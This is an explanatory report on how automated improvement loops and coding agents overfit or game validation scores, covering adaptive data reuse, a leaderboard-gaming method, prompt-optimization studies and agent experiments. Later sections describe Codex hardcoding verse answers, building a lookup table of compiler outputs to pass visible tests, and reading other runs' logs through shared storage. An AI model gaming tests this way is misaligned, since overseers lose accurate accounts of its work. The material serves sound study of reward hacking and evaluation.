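Developers do something similar when they choose a model's variables. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated this with 10,000 variables unrelated to the labels, 10,000 training items and another 10,000 items for checking. Their simulated analyst kept only variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, then let the 500 strongest vote on each answer. No method can predict such labels better than chance, which is 50%, but the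 model scored over 63% on both sets. On fresh data it did no better than chance. The analyst had taken the usual precaution of checking each variable on separate data, but then used the same data to score the finished model.

### Climbing a leaderboard without learning anything

Blum and Hardt turned this effect into an attack on contest leaderboards. During a contest, Kaggle scores submissions on one part of the hidden test data and publishes the results. It uses the rest to determine the final ranking. An entrant who wants a high public score on a yes-or-no task can get one without looking at the data:

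1. Submit k lists of random answers.
2. Read the score of each list.
3. Throw away the lists that scored below 50%.
4. For each question, submit the answer that most of the remaining lists give.

Each list that survives step 3 agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance. With 2,000 questions, the surplus is only about 0.9 points per list on average. But the lists were random, so their mistakes are unrelated, and a majority vote strengthens the small surplus they have in common. A normal approximation gives the following public scores for 2,000 questions, where the true accuracy is always 50%:

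| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote of the better half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.8% | 55.0% |
| 1,000 | 53.6% | 65.5% |

Making ten times as many submissions raises the score of the best single list by less than a point, but it raises the score of the vote by more than ten points. With k submissions and n validation examples, the gain grows as √(log k / n) for the best list and as √(k / n) for the vote.

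Blum and Hardt ran the attack on 12,000 simulated labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The public score rose steadily with the number of submissions, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed at about 50%. The attacker does not need to know which labels the leaderboard uses. Rounding scores to five decimal places, as Kaggle did, does not prevent the attack, because the score of a lucky list of guesses typically differs from chance by far more than the rounding error.

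The attack is a worst case, and people trying to build a good model may overfit far less. Blum and Hardt also examined 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle contest on photo quality and found little overfitting. The leading entries tended to do slightly worse on the public part of the data than on the private part, by an amount that random splitting could explain. But Dwork and colleagues point to Kaggle contests in which scores on the reused data were clearly too high.

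One explanation Blum and Hardt offer for the good cases is that many entrants use the leaderboard only to check whether their latest model is well ahead of their previous best. This check reveals very little about the hidden answers, and Blum and Hardt's leaderboard design, the Ladder, limits entrants to the same kind of check. The agent in autoresearch learns more from its log of scores. It isn't trying to reconstruct the validation data, but an agent could accidentally carry out a weak version of the attack if it combined all the features or models that had raised the score a little.

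### A model of the optimizer's curse

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how far such loops overstate their progress. Their loops edited the instructions that a language model follows when it answers questions, not training code. In each round, a model from the Qwen family received the current instruction and four mistakes made with it, then wrote four new versions. The loop scored these on a small validation set and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. Hu and Tang tried this on three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting messages from bank customers into 77 types (Banking77), and school mathematics (GSM8K). They measured real accuracy on 600 held-out items.

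Their model splits the measured gain of each candidate into three parts:

measured gain = true gain + shared error + own error.

All the candidates in a round have the same shared error, because the loop compares them with one incumbent on one set of items. It moves them all up or down together, so it does not affect which of them wins. The own errors do. Let s be the standard deviation of the true gains, e the standard deviation of the own errors, and κ the average maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution (1.03 for four candidates, 1.77 for sixteen). On a fresh validation set, the measured gain of the best-scoring candidate is then too high by an average of

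κ × e² / √(s² + e²).

Suppose four candidates have true gains with a standard deviation, s, of 5 points. With 16 validation items, e might be 5.6 points, and the winner would look 4.3 points better than it is. With 256 items, sixteen times as many, e falls by a factor of four, to 1.4 points. The overstatement falls by a factor of eleven, to 0.4 points, because the real differences between the candidates mostly decide which one wins. If the candidates are all equally good, s is zero and the formula reduces to κ × e, as in the example of the useless edits.

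Hu and Tang checked this against runs where they had also scored every candidate on the held-out items. They compared the winner's measured advantage over the average candidate in its round with its real advantage. The formula predicted the ratio between the two with an average error of 0.06, or 0.03 when they replaced the normal distribution with the actual spread of true gains. With 16 validation items, the real advantage was 1% to 51% of the measured one, depending on the task and model.

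Most of the edits were harmful, which makes it a bigger problem when one is accepted by luck. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version, and stronger models were little better at proposing improvements.

### Final scores and real gains

Hu and Tang then ran a larger study whose hypotheses they had written down in advance, with eight runs for each combination of task, model and validation set size. Every loop reused one validation set throughout. With 16 items, the final validation score was 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy, depending on the task and model, while with 256 items it was 1 to 5 points above.

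A loop could make real progress even when the gap was large. On TREC, the smaller of the two Qwen models gained 13.7 points in held-out accuracy with 16 validation items and 24.2 with 256. On Banking77, however, the loops with 16 items raised their validation score by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points. On the mathematics task, held-out gains were small whatever the size of the validation set.

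A final program's gap can include luck that the original program already had, so Hu and Tang also calculated the overstatement, which compares the measured gain with the real one. They did this in follow-up experiments with newer models, including loops that began with a competent instruction instead of a single sentence. They also tested two widely used tools for improving instructions, GEPA and MIPROv2. GEPA has a language model reflect on mistakes and rewrite the instruction, then returns the version with the best validation score. MIPROv2 writes a fixed set of instructions, then searches among them.

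The results were worst for searches that started from something good, where little real improvement remained to be found:

| Search | Task | Reported gain, 16 items | Real gain, 16 items | Reported gain, 256 items | Real gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop from a competent instruction | TREC | 12.5 | −2.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Loop from a competent instruction | Banking77 | 14.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
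| GEPA from its own best program | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA from its own best program | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

The rows for the loop are averages of only four runs. Hu and Tang added four more runs after seeing these results. Over all eight, the overstatement on TREC was 16.3 points with 16 items and 1.4 points with 256. On Banking77, it was 11.5 points with 16 items and 1.5 points with 256.

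When GEPA started from one sentence and used 16 validation items, its validation score rose by 38.8 points on TREC, but the real gain was 19.2. On Banking77, theSCORE rose by 18.8 points and the real gain was 1.2. On the mathematics task, where the model already got 95% right, the score rose by 6.2 points although the program had become 0.9 points worse. GEPA uses these validation scores to choose between programs. Its developers used separate test sets to measure the gains they published.

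MIPROv2's validation scores overstated its gains less, perhaps because it does not write new instructions in response to earlier scores. With 16 items on Banking77, its programs gained 5 points on validation but were actually 1.6 points worse than the original, an overstatement of 6.6 points. With 256 items the overstatement was 2.4 points, but there were only five runs at each size, so the difference could be due to chance.

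More validation data made the reported scores more accurate but did not always produce a better program. MIPROv2's real gain on TREC rose from 5.8 to 11.4 points with the larger set, while GEPA's did not rise. Scoring a program on 256 items takes sixteen times as many evaluations as scoring it on 16, so GEPA could try far fewer programs within the same budget. After 2,250 evaluations, it had collected 9 programs with the large set and 91 with the small one.

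### How a lucky incumbent blocks later edits

When a loop reuses one validation set, the incumbent's score keeps any boost it got by chance. Suppose the incumbent scores 1 point too high, and the agent then writes an edit that truly improves the program by half a point. If the edited program doesn't get the same lucky boost, it will on average score half a point below the incumbent, and the loop will usually discard it, an effect Hu and Tang call lock-in.

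Lock-in also keeps out most useless edits. Suppose the loop tests 100 useless edits in a row, and the noise in each score is independent. If it drew new validation data for every comparison, it would accept about 50 of them. On a reused set, an edit has to beat the best score so far. The first has a one-in-two chance, the second one in three, and so on, which adds up to about four false improvements in 100 attempts. Blum and Hardt use similar reasoning to show that the number of new best scores grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts. With 2,000 items and the noise from the earlier example, the final best score would be about 1.25 points too high.

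But an edited program usually keeps most of its parent's answers, including those that were right by luck. The more of these lucky answers it keeps, the weaker the barrier is, and the further a chain of useless edits can raise the validation score.

Hu and Tang found signs of lock-in but could not isolate it. With 16 items, changes that replaced an incumbent chosen in an earlier round overstated their gains by 5.2 points on average, whereas the formula for fresh data, adjusted for the loop having accepted the change, predicted 9.7. For changes made in the first round, when no incumbent had been chosen by its score, the same calculation predicted an average of 9.0 points and the observed average was 9.1, though the predictions were off by several points on individual tasks. We would expect this pattern if lucky incumbents make it harder for later candidates to pass.

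It is less clear that lock-in prevents much real progress. Almost no candidates in late rounds were clearly better than the incumbent. About 14% had a held-out gain between 0 and 1.8 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 600 items. In the one setting where Hu and Tang drew a new validation set every round, the final program was no better, although they had only three runs. Stricter rules for accepting an edit did not improve complete runs either.

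### From instructions to training code

Training code is usually validated on far more than 16 or even 256 items, so we should not expect overstatements of 13 to 20 points there. But the gains a loop is looking for are usually smaller too, and they have to be judged against the noise. If an edit changes the correctness of 10% of answers, the standard error of the change in score is 7.9 points with 16 items and 0.7 with 2,000. A loop that looks for gains of half a point with 2,000 items therefore has the same ratio of gain to noise as one that looks for gains of 5.6 points with 16. Training code also adds noise from random seeds, which Hu and Tang's loops did not have because their models' weights never changed. Their formula implies that this extra noise makes the optimizer's curse worse if it differs from candidate to candidate.

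## How much do agents overfit in long runs?

Studies disagree widely about how much agents overfit in long runs. In 2025, researchers at Meta found that their agents' validation scores kept rising for days while performance on test data stalled and then fell. In 2026, much of the same team eliminated the decline by changing how they scored the programs. Another 2026 study let agents run for up to several hundred rounds and found almost no overfitting. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how reliable the scores were and whether the agents could see the validation answers.

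### Rising validation scores, falling test scores

The 2025 result comes from Toledo and colleagues, whose agents competed in 22 past Kaggle contests. Each script calculated its own validation score by five-fold cross-validation, which splits the training data into five parts and scores a model on each part after training it on the other four. A second language model read the average score from the script's output. The researchers awarded medals by comparing the final program's test score with Kaggle's private leaderboard. *MLE-bench* (2024), the paper that introduced these tasks, uses the private leaderboard because Kaggle entrants sometimes overfit the public one.

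Judged by its validation scores, AIDE won more and more medals over 24 hours, but its actual medal rate levelled off and then fell slightly. Toledo and colleagues also ran three agents ten times per contest, for 90 hours each time. Validation scores kept climbing throughout, but AIDE's medal rate stayed flat. The agent that used tree search improved for about 50 hours and then got worse. A greedy agent with the improved operators peaked at a medal rate of about 53% before it also declined.

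To find out where the agents lost medals, the researchers let them use test scores at different stages. When the agents used test scores for both the search and the final choice, the medal rate rose by 9.4 percentage points with tree search, 12.4 with evolutionary search, 15 with the improved greedy agent and 16.6 with AIDE. When they used test scores only for the final choice, it rose by 9 to 13 points. For tree search and evolutionary search, the final choice accounted for the entire gain. These agents had already written better programs than the ones they submitted, but missed them because they chose by validation score. The greedy agents also lost some medals because they had relied on misleading scores during the search.

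Toledo and colleagues call this systematic overfitting, but the 9 to 13 points are an upper limit on what a better way of choosing programs could recover, because choosing by test score also benefits from luck on the test set. Suppose an agent has written 50 equally good programs whose test scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The best of them will score about 1.6 points above the average, which might be enough for a medal in a close contest, but no selection method could have identified it without the test scores. The same kind of luck affects their finding that submitting the three programs with the best validation scores and counting only the best test score adds about 10 points. The decline in the 90-hour runs is stronger evidence of overfitting, because the agents chose every program in those runs by validation score.

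### Hidden Consistent Evaluation

Hambardzumyan and colleagues, including Toledo, suspected that the scores were unreliable. When every script splits the data and scores itself, one script may get an easy split and another may contain a bug. In their example, from a contest to predict which of two chatbots' answers a person would prefer, the agent's script stored the correct outcomes as text but set the scoring function to expect the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function then returned an error of 0.0, a perfect result, for any predictions. A search that used this score would treat the script as its best program for the rest of the run.

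Their remedy, Hidden Consistent Evaluation, works as follows:

1. Before the search starts, split the labelled data at random into a training set (80%), a validation set (10%) and a selection set (10%). Use this split for every candidate and every run.
2. Give the agent the training set with its labels. Hide the labels of the other two sets.
3. When the agent submits a candidate, run it in a separate container (an isolated software environment) and compare its predictions with the hidden validation labels.
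4. Show the agent only the resulting score, and use that score to decide which programs to edit next.
5. When time runs out, choose the program with the best score on the selection set, which has played no part in the search.
6. Score that program on the contest's test data.

The protocol has a cost, because the final program learns from only 80% of the labelled data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues did not retrain it on the rest. Even so, their system did much better with the protocol than when the agents scored themselves:

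| Average percentile after | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Consistent Evaluation | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agents score their own programs | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

The researchers report gains of 13.0 percentile points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, though the averages in the table differ by 15.0 and 19.7. Each average has a standard error of about 4 points. Between 24 and 72 hours, the system's average rank with the protocol rose in 24 of the 30 contests, stayed at 100 in four, and fell by about 2 points in each of the other two. Choosing the final program by its test score would have added only about 4 points, and part of that gain would again have come from luck on the test set.

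### Did noisy scoring cause the decline?

Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that inconsistent scoring caused the earlier decline, and that the agents had not memorised the data. When they chose programs by validation score, test performance kept rising as the run went on, and choosing by the untouched selection set instead made little difference. They argue that if the search had overfitted the fixed validation set, test performance would have fallen and the selection set would have given clearly better results.

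A fixed split makes comparisons more reliable because candidates scored on the same items share part of their error. Suppose two equally good programs each get 80% of answers right. If the loop scores them on different samples of 2,000 items, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 1.3 points. If it scores both on the same 2,000 items and they differ in correctness on 10% of them, the standard deviation is 0.7 points. A loop that changes splits therefore keeps more programs by luck, even if no agent has learned anything about particular validation examples.

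But the experiment does not establish that noise was the main cause, because the protocol changed several things at once and the researchers measured the separate effect of only one, the selection set. The fixed split reduces noise, external scoring removes many bugs and makes the metric harder to game, and hidden labels stop a script from training on the answers. If the hidden labels produced much of the gain, memorisation was part of the problem.

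The protocol's advantage was already 16.5 points after 3 hours, so most of it cannot have come from a decline late in the run. Unreliable scores may have misled the agents from the start. Cross-validation may also have slowed them down, because a script that uses five folds trains five models for each score. The self-scoring agents' results hardly changed after 24 hours. Their average percentile fell by half a point, far less than the standard error, while their medal rate rose from 46.5% to 47.5%. These averages show a long plateau more clearly than the decline from an early peak that Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe.

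Validation scores can be inaccurate even when test performance rises. A program's validation score can rise by 5 points when the program has improved by only 3, and neither the comparison with the selection set nor the one with the test set would necessarily reveal the difference. The researchers warn that true overfitting may become a problem when agents have more computing power.

### What happened when people reused test data

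Several years earlier, machine-learning researchers had a similar argument about overfitting in their own work. For almost a decade, they had tuned their models and compared them on the same test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs, much as an improvement loop reuses its validation set. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues followed the original procedures to build new test sets, with 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. The models' accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the new CIFAR-10 set and by 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet set.

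This looks like severe overfitting, but the pattern of the losses suggests otherwise. If years of reuse had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most, since they came from the most rounds of tuning. On CIFAR-10 they lost the least. The best model led an older one, VGG, by 5.4 points on the old test set and by 10.6 on the new one. Across all the CIFAR-10 models, the relationship was roughly

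new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7,

with both accuracies in per cent. Each point gained on the old images therefore went with about 1.7 points on the new ones. On ImageNet the figure was 1.1. The order of the models barely changed on either dataset.

Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. Like the makers of ImageNet, they paid workers to pick out the images that showed a given object. They then built three versions of the new ImageNet test set, which differed in how often workers had selected the images. Depending on the version, average accuracy ranged from 11.8 points below that on the original test set to 2.1 points above it. However, they could not rule out that reuse of the original test set had lowered all models' accuracy on new images by about the same amount. This would not change the ranking or the slope.

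Kaggle contests usually split one test set at random into public and private parts, which avoids the problem of harder images. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared scores on the two parts in 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. In the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average difference was mostly within 2 points in either direction and centred on zero. Even the top tenth of submissions showed little sign of overfitting in one contest with 35,247 submissions and a public test set of 249,344 items. In a contest run for the insurer Allstate, the public scores of the top tenth were about 1 point too high.

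Five of the 34 contests had larger gaps. In one, the split between public and private data was not random, and the others had very little independent data, such as a public test set of 90 items or recordings from seven people. Some mild overfitting probably occurred, because a more sensitive statistical test found more differences between public and private scores than random splitting would produce, especially among the top submissions. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest that a test set should have at least 10,000 examples. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a later history of the platform, also identifies contests with large average gaps between the two scores, but does not establish that reuse caused them.

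Recht and colleagues offer two explanations for why so much reuse of the test set did so little harm. The first, suggested by Blum and Hardt, is that people mostly use the score just to check for a new best. The second is that the models people train vary much less than the models they could write down in principle. Standard methods applied to the same training data produce a limited range of models, and perhaps few of those happen to suit the test set unusually well.

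### Can another agent rebuild the result from a few words?

Agents allow a direct test of the second explanation, because a fresh agent has no information about an earlier run except what someone gives it. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude Opus run a loop much like autoresearch on eight tasks. Five tasks were to classify census records, synthetic gene data, film reviews and two sets of images. The other three were to train a language model, an image generator and a model that predicts which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The agent could read its validation score but had no access to the validation examples. The validation sets contained 5,000 to 50,000 items, or 5 million tokens for the language model, and the held-out sets were equally large.

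Validation and held-out scores improved together on all eight tasks. In a second set of runs, where the agents were told only whether each model had beaten the best so far, the two scores differed by at most 1.9 percentage points on the five classification tasks.

Whenever an agent in the first set of runs reached a new best validation score, the researchers tested whether a few words could convey what it had found:

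1. A second agent reads the notes and code of the original agent, then writes a description of at most 32 or 64 tokens. Other agents check drafts for gaps and ambiguities.
2. A fresh agent receives the description and the training data. It gets no validation data, no code from the original run and no record of the search.
3. The fresh agent writes and runs a training script. Its instructions forbid it to tune settings or try several random seeds.
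4. The researchers score the new model on the validation set and compare it with the original.

One CIFAR-10 description listed the network type, layer width, optimizer and a few settings. The language-model descriptions used a dense shorthand that would mean little to anyone outside the field. One language-model recipe differed from the defaults in about 30 choices, yet fresh agents could match its performance from a 16-token description. With 8 tokens, the results were much worse because the description omitted the batch size and two details of the model's design.

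Each checkpoint is a point at which the original agent set a new best score. The fresh agents matched the original at 38 of 41 checkpoints, both with 32 tokens and with 64. At each length, two of the failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10.

A model counted as a match if its validation score was no more than about 5% worse in relative terms. On the film reviews, the agents with one-bit feedback finished at 94.3%, and the agents that saw scores did about as well or slightly worse, so just under 90% would be enough for a match. Agents with a blank description averaged 91.1% on held-out data. On the census task, a blank description gave 79.2%, when about 78% would have been enough. We therefore learn little from a match on these two tasks about what the description contributed. A match on the gene data is more informative, because a blank description gave only 61.8% and the best models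 reached about 75%.

### Why a short description limits overfitting

Blum and Hardt's bound, 2k × exp(−2ε²n), applies only to k programs fixed in advance. A limit on the length of the description extends it to an adaptive search, because every possible description can then be listed before anyone looks at the validation data. Each description, together with the training data and the fresh agent's random choices, determines one program, so the list of possible programs is fixed too. The search can only pick from this list, even if it uses validation results to choose.

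If a description has at most B tokens from a vocabulary of V, there are at most V^(B+1) descriptions. Putting this number in place of k and solving for ε gives the bound that Bertran and colleagues use. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the fresh agent's validation score is at most

√( ((B + 1) × ln V + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) ).

The margin depends on the ratio of description length to validation set size, so a longer description needs proportionally more validation data for the same guarantee. For 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 95% confidence, the margin is 19.6 percentage points with 5,000 validation items and 6.2 with 50,000. Both margins are far wider than the gaps in the experiments. Bertran and colleagues call the bound loose because it counts every 32-token string, nearly all of which are gibberish. If a description amounted to 20 choices with 8 options each, there would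 be 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible recipes, and the margin would be 6.7 points with 5,000 items and 2.1 with 50,000.

The bound applies to losses between 0 and 1, such as the share of wrong answers, so it does not directly cover bits per byte. It also covers only the fresh agent's model, not the original. If the fresh agent's model performs as well as the original, the original probably did not rely on quirks of the validation set.

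Information may also leak through Claude's own training, since CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are public and Claude may have seen some of their validation data. A short description could then draw on knowledge that the bound doesn't count. Bertran and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, because the agents improved gradually instead of starting with their best model, and very short descriptions failed. They acknowledge that only datasets collected after the language model's training would settle the question.

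### A run designed to overfit

The researchers then tried to make the same agents overfit. They told the agents that their only goal was to maximise the validation score, and gave them full access to the validation examples and answers. For five tasks they also shrank the validation set. They cut CIFAR-10's from 5,000 images to 200 and ImageNet's from 25,000 to 500, keeping only 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They deliberately made some labels wrong in CIFAR-10 and the gene data.

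The agents found they could raise the score by training on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score. Fresh agents with descriptions of up to 128 tokens reproduced none of these 38 results, but they reproduced 58 of the other 64.

The perfect detection rate follows almost automatically from the thresholds, so it is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a model scores 90% on validation data but only 80% on held-out data. To count as a match, a fresh agent without validation access would need about 86%, so its model would have to be 6 points better than the original. The 58 successes are more informative because they show that the test rarely raises a false alarm. But the test can miss milder overfitting. If the original scored 90% on validation data and 88% on held-out data, a fresh agent that got 88% would pass, even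 though the original's validation score was 2 points too high.

We can't tell from this experiment how much each change contributed to the overfitting, because on some tasks the researchers changed the instructions, access, validation set size and label quality together. For the language model, image generator and preference model, they changed only the instructions and access, and the agents still trained on the validation data. A large validation set therefore offers little protection if the agent can read the answers and has strong instructions to maximise the score.

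### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Validation data | Could the agent's code use the answers? | Performance on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toledo and colleagues | Splits made by each script | Yes | Levelled off, then fell in the longest runs |
| Hambardzumyan and colleagues, with the protocol | The same 10% of the labelled data throughout | No | Kept rising for 72 hours |
| Bertran and colleagues, main runs | 5,000 to 50,000 items, or 5 million tokens | No | Rose with the validation score |
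| Bertran and colleagues, stress test | 200 to 5,000 items, or 5 million tokens | Yes | Stalled or fell while the validation score rose |

Studies that hid the answers found less overfitting. Hiding them stops a script from training on the data used to score it, which is the most direct form of overfitting. A loop can still keep programs that scored well by luck, so the amount of validation data also matters. Bertran and colleagues used at least 5,000 items per task in their main runs, whereas Hu and Tang found final scores 13 to 20 points too high when their loops reused only 16 items. Most of the Kaggle contests with large gaps also had very small test sets.

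The choice of metric makes some of the disagreement look bigger than it is. Toledo and colleagues counted medals, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues used ranks among human entrants. When many entrants have nearly the same score, a tiny difference can move a program many places. Ranks can therefore shift a lot even without overfitting, which is why Roelofs and colleagues chose not to study changes in rank. A loss of 9 to 13 points in the medal rate is compatible with accuracy gaps of only a point or two, like those Bertran and colleagues found.

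The length of a run matters mainly because real improvements become harder to find. In the main runs of Bertran and colleagues, the agents set only four to eight new best scores per task, and some of the gains were large. On the gene data, held-out accuracy rose from 57% at the first checkpoint to about 75% for the best models. Luck could hardly have produced a gain of that size. With 20,000 validation items, if an edit changes the correctness of 10% of answers, the measured change in accuracy has a standard error of about 0.2 points. By contrast, the last edit the agent kept in the early autoresearch run was only a new random seed.

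Fifty hours of search may therefore be harmless on one task and too long on another. The risk is greatest when an agent starts from a well-tuned script and looks for gains smaller than the noise in the validation score. None of these experiments tested that case over a long run. The agents in the Kaggle studies wrote their first programs from scratch, and Bertran and colleagues' agents began with simple starter code, so all had large improvements to find at first.

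## When do agents memorise the evaluation data or exploit the scorer?

An agent memorises the validation answers when it copies them into the code or the training data. When Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the answers, the agents trained on them, so luck had little to do with their high scores. Luck matters more when an agent writes candidates without using the answers, since some may happen to suit the validation set. An agent can also exploit a fault in the scorer, the program that calculates the score. Both are forms of metric gaming, which most researchers call reward hacking.

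*Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, a public test of language models, gives a simple example. A model sees a few labelled plants and has to write a rule that explains which ones are toxic. It could write that plants with purple leaves are toxic, or just list the toxic plants by name. Both answers get full marks on those plants, but if the testers rename the plants, only the rule still works.

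Memorisation can inflate a score far more than luck can. Suppose a model gets 80% of 2,000 validation items right, with a standard error of 0.9 points. If the agent writes the answers to 100 of the 400 missed items into the script, the score rises by 5 points but accuracy on new data stays the same. A script that looks up every answer scores 100% on a validation set of any size. Memorised answers are easier to detect than lucky edits, though, because they are visible in the code.

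### Claude Code and Codex on the same task

Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues came across memorisation by accident while improving an app that checks whether people have learned the Quran by heart. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, they describe how they gave Claude Code and Codex the same task from the app. A program receives the automatic transcript of a recording. It must name the verses the person recited and assign each word to its verse, or reject the recording if it isn't a recitation. The researchers had 258 recordings from users, four of which were not recitations. The score was

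score = detection error + split error + abstention error.

Detection error measures how much the program's set of verses differs from the correct set. Split error is the share of words it fails to put in the right verse, and abstention error is the share of non-recitations it fails to reject. Lower is better, and a program that rejects everything scores 2.

Each agent started from such a program and had 30 experiments or one hour to improve it. Claude Code used Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex used GPT-5.5. Every verse has a six-digit number, so the researchers could look for memorised answers by counting the different six-digit numbers in the final code.

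| Run | Final score | Experiments | Lines of code | Verse numbers in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 1 | 0.0875 | 13 | 202 | 0 |
| Claude Code 2 | 0.0852 | 12 | 292 | 0 |
| Claude Code 3 | 0.0621 | 13 | 341 | 0 |
| Codex 1 | 0.0061 | 30 | 456 | 39 |
| Codex 2 | 0.0101 | 16 | 387 | 19 |
| Codex 3 | 0.0050 | 22 | 486 | 41 |

Codex's average score was about a tenth of Claude Code's (lower is better). All six runs used the same basic algorithm, which standardises the spelling, uses short word sequences to find the right chapter, aligns the transcript with the text and groups the words by verse. After 13 experiments, Codex was only modestly ahead, at 0.026 to 0.044. Claude Code stopped at about that point and refused to write special cases for individual recordings, while Codex carried on and wrote them. One of Codex's programs mapped a particular garbled transcript directly to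 the right verse number.

Two Codex programs scored better than the reference answers, which scored about 0.008 because the researchers had labelled two recordings inconsistently. Some of the verse numbers in Codex's code may be legitimate, because the count includes constants such as the verse where a chapter begins. Claude Code's programs contained none of either kind.

Memorisation was easy because the loop scored each program on the same recordings the agent was working on, and the failure report printed the correct verse numbers whenever a program got a recording wrong.

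### The same task with held-out recordings

For a second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues changed four things. They held out 107 recordings and left 151 for the loop, removed the correct answers from the failure reports, told both agents about the held-out recordings, and ran each agent in a fresh, isolated copy of the project. This time, Codex's final programs contained no verse numbers.

| Run | Score in the loop | Held-out score | Held-out score without abstention error |
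|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 1 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Claude Code 2 | 0.098 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| Claude Code 3 | 0.066 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| Codex 1 | 0.008 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| Codex 2 | 0.045 | 0.588 | 0.088 |
| Codex 3 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.079 |

The researchers predicted that Codex's scores would drop much more than Claude Code's on held-out data. Codex's average gap was 0.231, compared with 0.052 for Claude Code, but most of that comes from one recording that the second Codex program wrongly accepted. The held-out set had only two non-recitations, so this mistake lowered the program's score by 0.5. Without it, Codex's average gap is 0.065.

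On detection and splitting, Codex averaged 0.085 on held-out data and Claude Code averaged 0.121, where lower is better. Codex's core algorithm therefore transferred better, which the researchers had not expected. The two agents' best programs scored almost the same, so Codex's better average came from its consistency.

Codex still overfitted in the ordinary way. Its first and third programs scored five to six times lower in the loop than its second, but only slightly lower on held-out detection and splitting. The extra tuning barely improved held-out results, though it did no visible harm.

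Three runs per agent are too few to show that Codex tends to memorise and Claude Code doesn't. If the two agents were equally good, all three Codex runs would beat all three Claude Code runs one time in 20. The study also covers only one task and one version of each agent, and the two agents ran on different days.

We also can't tell which of the four changes stopped the memorisation. The paper's conclusion credits "one paragraph of disclosure", although an earlier passage correctly warns against singling out one cause. Adding a held-out set without telling the agents could hardly have changed their behaviour, since memorised answers would still have lowered the score in the loop. But removing the answers from the failure reports may have mattered as much as the disclosure. Separating their effects would require an experiment that changes only one of them.

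The best program has since replaced the app's hand-built software. It scored 0.079 on the held-out recordings, against 0.760 for the old software (lower is better). This tenfold difference depends heavily on one wrongly accepted recording, and without abstention error the new program is about three times better. The researchers also used the held-out scores to pick the program, so its score may slightly overstate its performance.

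Both agents independently flagged the same training recording as probably mislabelled and chose not to fit it. The researchers checked the label and corrected it. An agent that hardcodes the expected answer for such an item hides the labelling error.

### When runs are not isolated

Agents can also find information that nobody meant to give them. During early attempts at the second study, a Codex agent read the logs of earlier runs and the unfinished solution of a Claude Code agent, which it could access because the runs shared version-control storage. Claude Code twice saved advice for future runs in its long-term memory, though no later run picked it up. The instructions did not forbid either action.

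Askarbekuly and colleagues discarded the contaminated attempts and repeated them in fresh copies with only the files each run needed. The six runs of the first study also shared storage, so the researchers can't rule out that one run read another's work. Copying from Claude Code would not explain the verse numbers in Codex's programs, but it could have made the runs more alike, in which case three runs would provide less evidence than three independent ones.

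### What hidden tests can detect

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far visible tests overstate the quality of larger programs, using 30 tasks that range from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check each feature separately, while the hidden tests combine features that the written specification already requires. Nearly all agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, depending on the search method.

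In the most extreme case, Codex had to write a C compiler. It used an existing compiler to work out the correct outputs for the visible tests, then stored them in a 2,900-line table. The resulting program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE, which ran the search, chose the table because it scored higher. One such candidate is therefore enough to make a loop go wrong, even if no other candidate exploits the tests.

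Deliberate exploits like this were rare in *SpecBench*. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores reward hacking. That term is too broad, since an agent can also fail the hidden tests because they are harder. When they added combined features to the visible tests, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task. They also tested a C compiler that Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, and found a gap of 14.5 points. This was mainly because the compiler accepted invalid programs, a problem its developers' test suite had never checked for.

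An earlier version of the study, on GPU code, found that the problem grew with the length of the search. The share of cases in which code ran faster by itself but did not speed up the training of a full model rose from 26% after 10 steps to 58% after 100. Asking the agent to review its work for signs of gaming after each new best score reduced the final rate from 78.5% to 59.1%, but on a set of programming-contest problems it raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

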